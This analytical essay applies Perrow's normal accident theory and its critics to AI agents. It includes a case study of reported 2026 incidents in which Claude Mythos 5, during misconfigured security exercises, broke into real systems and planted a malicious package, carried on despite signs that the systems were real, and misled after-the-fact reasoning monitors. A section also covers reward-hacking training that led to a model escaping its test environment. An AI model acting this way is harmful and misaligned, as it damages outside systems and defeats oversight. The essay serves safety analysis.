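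Adding backups can eventually make a system less safe. Suppose each guard at a weapons store misses an intruder with probability *p*, independently of the others, and has a small probability *q* of being a traitor who lets the intruder in. With *k* guards, the chance of a theft is roughly *pᵏ* + *kq*. If *p* is 1 in 10 and *q* is 1 in 2,000, the second guard cuts the risk from about 10% to 1.1%, and the fourth brings it down to 0.21%, but the fifth raises it to 0.25%. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force in more detail and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. So redundancy has a limit, which depends on how independent the backups are. The carrier crews' backups were unusually independent because separate teams set the arresting engines by hand in separate compartments.

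Leveson and colleagues remark that the near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or a well-defended system. Sagan, as quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought the military had "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected", but attributed the problems he found to "the inherent limits of organizational safety". To tell luck from good defences, we would need to know how many working safeguards stood between each incident and a catastrophe, and how independent they were. The near misses do refute the view that a clean record shows an organisation has its hazards under control.

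### Two theories or one?

In a 1994 article, Perrow praised Sagan's book for bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity", and he used its findings as evidence against what both men called high reliability theory. La Porte and Rochlin replied the same year, in *A Rejoinder to Perrow*, that they had never held the theory he was attacking. They had described how certain organisations coped with hazardous work, without promising that others could copy them or that accidents would never happen, and they considered their approach and Perrow's complementary.

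The Berkeley group's reply fairly describes their own work, which is full of caveats. Other writers on high reliability were bolder, and Leveson and colleagues summarise the school as asserting that organisations can avoid system accidents by creating the right behaviour and attitudes. But the reply also leaves little of the challenge to Perrow, who could agree with the group if it claimed only that some organisations do very well for a long time.

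Jos Rijpma tried to connect the theories in *Complexity, Tight-Coupling and Reliability* (1997) by asking how each high-reliability practice affects complexity and coupling. Extra checks catch errors but also make a system harder to understand. Encouraging people to hold different views of a situation helps them notice surprises, but it can slow them down when they have no time to argue. Rijpma's approach seems more useful than asking which school is right, because an organisation can examine how each practice affects its own system.

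Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) proposed a different way to reconcile the two theories in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory*, arguing that they seem to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. Perrow rejected this in his reply, *What's Needed Is Application, Not Reconciliation*.

Time explains part of the disagreement, since a Berkeley researcher could study a plant for a whole career without seeing an accident. But Perrow's worry doesn't depend on waiting that long, because an industry with 400 plants that each average one serious accident in a thousand years will average one every two and a half years, though nearly every plant has a spotless record. The important measures for policy are the accident rate across all the plants and the harm each accident does. Neither school measured these, so it is not surprising that Haavik (2021),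 in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found the core arguments "remarkably stable over the years".

### Safety by design

Leveson and colleagues think both schools misread air traffic control, the best-known example. They argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and flights into phases, and limited what passes between them. They also reserved different airspace for different kinds of flying, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers had noticed this too. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in a note that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge", with fixed rules such as five-mile intervals.

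Perrow had said much the same and placed air traffic control near the middle of his chart, so its good record does not contradict him. If anything, it supports his advice to decouple. Calling a system loosely coupled after it has proved safe risks circularity, but here the evidence is a set of rules that anyone could have inspected beforehand. The argument is weaker for aircraft carriers. Leveson and colleagues say that crews can delay or divert aircraft, which is true in peacetime, but the Berkeley researchers considered carrier flying the most extreme and least stable activity they studied.

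Even air traffic control is not completely decoupled. Leveson and colleagues count cockpit collision-warning devices among the things that keep aircraft apart. In July 2002, two aircraft under Swiss radar control were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. One crew's device advised them to climb while the controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other crew descended as their own device advised, and the collision killed 71 people. A safety device and a controller had interacted in just the way Perrow warned about. Hopkins could fairly call the accident a management failure as well, because German investigators also criticised the Swiss company for leaving one controller to do the work of two during maintenance.

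Leveson and colleagues mainly object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. They accept that backups add complexity and cannot protect against design errors. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that nobody can wire them wrongly, and several of these measures make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues add that designers can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting how it will sink. Perrow himself recommended redesign, so these arguments count more against his claim that accidents are inevitable than against his advice.

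Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the idea that a good culture is enough. The Berkeley researchers spoke of reliability, which in engineering means that a part does what its specification requires. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours. People who do their jobs perfectly cannot make up for a design in which correct actions combine to cause an accident.

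Safer designs are usually less efficient, and Dulac and colleagues regard how much risk to accept as a moral and political choice that engineers cannot settle. For nuclear power, there is also a factual dispute about how much redesign can achieve. Leveson and colleagues suggest that Perrow generalised from the one basic reactor design that dominated in the United States. According to the Ohio University review, his answer is that better designs would help somewhat but could not remove the danger of system accidents. Any large reactor keeps producing enormous heat for days after it shuts down, and that heat has to be removed. Perrow later softened his position a little, writing in *Accidents, Normal* that people may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

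## What do these criticisms change when the theory is applied to AI?

Most of the objections to Perrow's theory were already in print when researchers began applying it to AI. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, borrowed the most from it. He argued that AI systems meet all the criteria for normal accidents, because many are too opaque for operators to trace an error and too fast for anyone to stop one. He regarded such accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability", but made an exception for systems whose output people act on slowly, such as those that produce risk scores for sentencing, because there is time to catch mistakes. He also adopted Perrow's claim that safety features can cause accidents by adding complexity. He did not answer Hopkins or Leveson, and he listed *Challenger* among the failures that researchers have used the theory to understand, though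 Perrow did not consider it a normal accident.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, treated Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in some systems as an open question and answered it with the research on high-reliability organisations. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. For example, police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at an event can check each alarm before acting, but an officer with a face-recognition body camera cannot do so while confronting somebody who may be armed. Dietterich does not address the objection that the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records.

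In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) accept Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable but do more to address his critics' objections. They score each application and each thing the AI controls separately, and they rate the possible harm separately from the likelihood of an accident. Leveson wanted both of these changes, among others. They admit that the line between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective". Harm is also hard to rate. They put the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars, but add in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in a sleeping person's hair and paramedics had to free the person.

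In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) return to Perrow's chart to classify AI. They place "current AI" at a single point, complex but loosely coupled, and expect future AI to join nuclear plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems. They add two properties, that AI is easy to obtain and that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. They do not discuss Perrow's critics, and they cite Chernobyl as confirming his theory, although he had excluded that accident too.

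Work from 2026 is more cautious about the theory or points to other causes of accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island come from unforeseeable interactions. It argues that people knew of the dangers and did not act. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are coming to accept warning signs as normal, as NASA did before *Challenger*, and presents this as a complement to Perrow's theory.

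### One model, two deployments

Suppose a company uses the same model as a chatbot whose answers a person reads, and as an agent that can send emails, change files and run programs on live systems. The two uses score very differently on Perrow's lists of features.

| Feature | Chatbot with a human reader | Agent with live tools |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the model | Limited | Limited |
| Connections | One, to the reader | Many, some shared with other software |
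| Feedback loops | Few, all through the reader | Many, since each result affects the next action |
| Information | Direct: the reader sees the answer | Indirect: staff piece events together from logs |
| Time to react | As long as the reader likes | Often seconds |
| Substitutes | Another source or an expert | Only the backups somebody set up |
| Likely position | Fairly linear, loosely coupled | Complex, tightly coupled |

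The chatbot falls near the assembly line on Perrow's chart and the agent near the nuclear plant, so analysts should classify each deployment rather than AI as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes systems that produce text for people to review from agents whose failures may leave no opportunity to intervene. Linking agents together also changes where a deployment belongs on the chart. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an error that would stay isolated in a single agent can pass unnoticed down a chain of agents that accept one another's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that evidence of this happening in deployed systems is still limited.

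Another rater could reasonably dispute the chatbot's position, because the table treats the model as one component. Bianchi and colleagues count the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model, towards its complexity, which would move the chatbot next to the university. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a model as one component hides the vast number of parts and human decisions inside it. Perrow gives no rule for choosing between these views.

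Coupling is easier to score, because anyone can measure how long an action takes to have an effect and check whether it can be undone. But coupling also depends on what people do. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening an AI system's coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This works only if the user thinks before confirming. Maas cites the American Patriot missile crews of 2003, who shot down friendly aircraft partly because they habitually trusted the system's requests.

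### The Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside firm. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

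These incidents can be read as system accidents. The internet connection was open, the instructions were wrong about it, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. The usual safeguards against misuse were off, as is standard in such tests, and one fictional target shared its name with a real company. Most of the harm required both the open connection and a model reckless enough to continue after seeing signs of the real internet.

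Hopkins would more likely see a management failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that a company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked outside evaluations. It had also described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier safety reports. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so, as with Davis-Besse, a warning existed but did not reach the people who could have used it.

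An analyst using Leveson's approach would start with the hazard, a model without safeguards that can reach outside systems, and ask why the design allowed it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, had already drawn seven lessons for AI from Leveson's field. Under her approach, the misconfiguration matters less than the design that let one wrong setting create the hazard. The models were also doing what they were told to do in the exercise, so a specification that left out the limits was part of the flaw.

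Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments would have prevented all four incidents. All three readings agree with that, so it can't help us choose between them. Other evidence could:

- **System accident:** records showing that competent people had searched for ways the exercises could go wrong and still missed this combination. Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within bounds. That shows that nobody had looked, which is weaker than showing that nobody could have foreseen it.
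- **Management failure:** records of warnings that went unheeded, or a lower incident rate at partners that ran similar exercises with stricter checks.
- **Design flaw:** similar incidents in tests where everyone followed the procedures and every setting was as intended.

There is already some evidence of the last kind. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The harm did not require a misconfiguration, which counts against blaming an unlucky combination of failures. The timing also counts against the system-accident reading, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, whereas the failures at Three Mile Island came within seconds. Testers can also stop a test safely, just as an aircraft carrier's crew can wave off a landing. Somebody watching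 could have intervened, so management and design explain these incidents better than Perrow's theory does.

Perrow's advice still applies. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, when they resumed, made isolation from the internet the default, a rule it also applies to its own cybersecurity tests. Isolation loosens coupling in Perrow's sense, because a mistake inside an isolated test cannot spread directly to somebody else's computers. It also makes the system simpler by removing connections. However, isolated tests are less realistic, and agents whose customers need them to work online cannot be isolated this way.

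### A component that looks for a way through

Perrow's argument relies on failures coinciding by chance, but an AI agent can make a dangerous combination much more likely. Suppose a fraction *g* of test environments have an accidental gap, and a run in one of these has a probability *h* of going through it. The accident rate is then *gh*. If *g* is one in a thousand and an ordinary program goes through the gap one time in a thousand, there will be one accident per million runs on average. An agent that spends ten hours trying everything that might complete its task could bring *h* close to 1, which would raise the rate to about one per thousand. Perrow's theory doesn't account for a component that searches for gaps in its own safeguards. The nearest parallels in the older debate are Sagan's unstable pilot and a guard who turns traitor, although Anthropic found no sign that the models had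 any goal beyond the exercise.

Discounting warnings is more familiar, since the operators at Three Mile Island also fitted contradictory readings to a mistaken picture of the plant. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context. The model in the incident seems to have settled on an explanation too early, as an operator might. But confusion was only part of the problem. When researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

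The same behaviour can also disable a backup. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. This is the kind of common-mode failure Perrow and Sagan warned about. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. Perrow's theory still helps explain why safeguards fail together, but Leveson's method suits the agent itself better because it starts from what the system must never do and applies even when an accident is not a coincidence.

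### Decisions made during development

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school start too late, because they study what military organisations do with software after receiving it, when designers and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He examined the American cruiser *Vincennes*'s 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John McCain*, and the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift.

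In the three accident cases, Ding traces the problems to requirements set early and weak links between developers and users. The military usually develops software in a fixed sequence, with users giving feedback near the end. This produces confusing controls, leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and makes known problems expensive to fix. For the Kabul airlift, developers revised the software repeatedly with its users, and Ding finds that this reduced the risks.

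Ding also describes a Patriot battery that failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991. A timing error built up when the computer ran for long periods. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long. Ding therefore says the accident was not "normal", which is right by Perrow's definition.

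Four cases can show how development contributes to accidents but not how often, and Kabul differed from the others in many ways besides its software. Ding is also a little unfair to Perrow, because Perrow included design among the sources of failure and recommended redesign. Ding's criticism applies better to people who use the theory to score a finished system without asking how it was developed.

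That history matters even more for AI, because training shapes how a model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. In spring 2026, Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

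### Do AI companies meet the conditions for high reliability?

The Berkeley organisations had nearly full technical knowledge, leaders who valued both safety and performance, ample resources and close outside scrutiny. AI companies clearly lack that level of technical knowledge. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, and the company calls building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use an open research problem. A carrier crew could practise with the same machinery for years, but what an AI company's staff learn about one model may be out of date within months. Anthropic was still testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September it was comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

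The evidence on priorities and resources is more mixed. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition has shifted the burden of proof onto those who want to slow down. But in 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. This shows that at least one company can put off some work for safety, much as an aircraft carrier can postpone flying. Holding back a major model while competitors released theirs would be a harder test.

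Outside scrutiny is improving from a low base. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's own report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has since given METR much more access, including the access to internal systems that Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. In a separate investigation of the four incidents, METR can question staff and read transcripts for at least eight weeks.

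This is progress, but the company still grants the access and negotiates the terms. Barkett and colleagues compare the industry's self-policing to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety work. They studied only three cases, all chosen because they were disasters, so they cannot say how often such arrangements end badly. Much of the evidence here also comes from Anthropic's own disclosures, and a less safe company could look safer by publishing less. Still, under Dietterich's rule, the gap in technical knowledge alone is reason to keep AI out of uses where a single error could be catastrophic.

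### A feasible test

AI companies keep detailed logs of how people use their models, so researchers could test Perrow's comparative claim better than Wolf could with refineries. They would choose deployments with similar hazards, such as coding agents that can change a company's live software. Before the study period, raters would score each deployment for complexity and coupling from a description that omits its name and safety record. They could use Williams and Yampolskiy's form, which covers how long an action takes to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they check it and how easily they can correct it. If the raters disagree widely, the critics are right that the concepts are too vague, and the study can stop there.

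Otherwise, the researchers would count incidents per run. A second panel that has not seen the scores would decide which incidents involved unexpected interactions. If Perrow is right, these will be more common where both complexity and coupling are high. The raters should also score management, for instance by whether staff verify settings and follow up on warnings. If the management scores predict the incidents and Perrow's two properties add nothing to the prediction, Hopkins has the better theory.

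An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. Its later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or fewer than 1 per 100 million. The first rate is more useful because it covers only runs in which the model could have reached the internet.

If the incident rate is 2 per 100,000 runs, a study would need about 1.2 million runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more runs if incidents cluster, as Anthropic's four did at one partner, and fewer if it also counted attempts that a monitor blocked.
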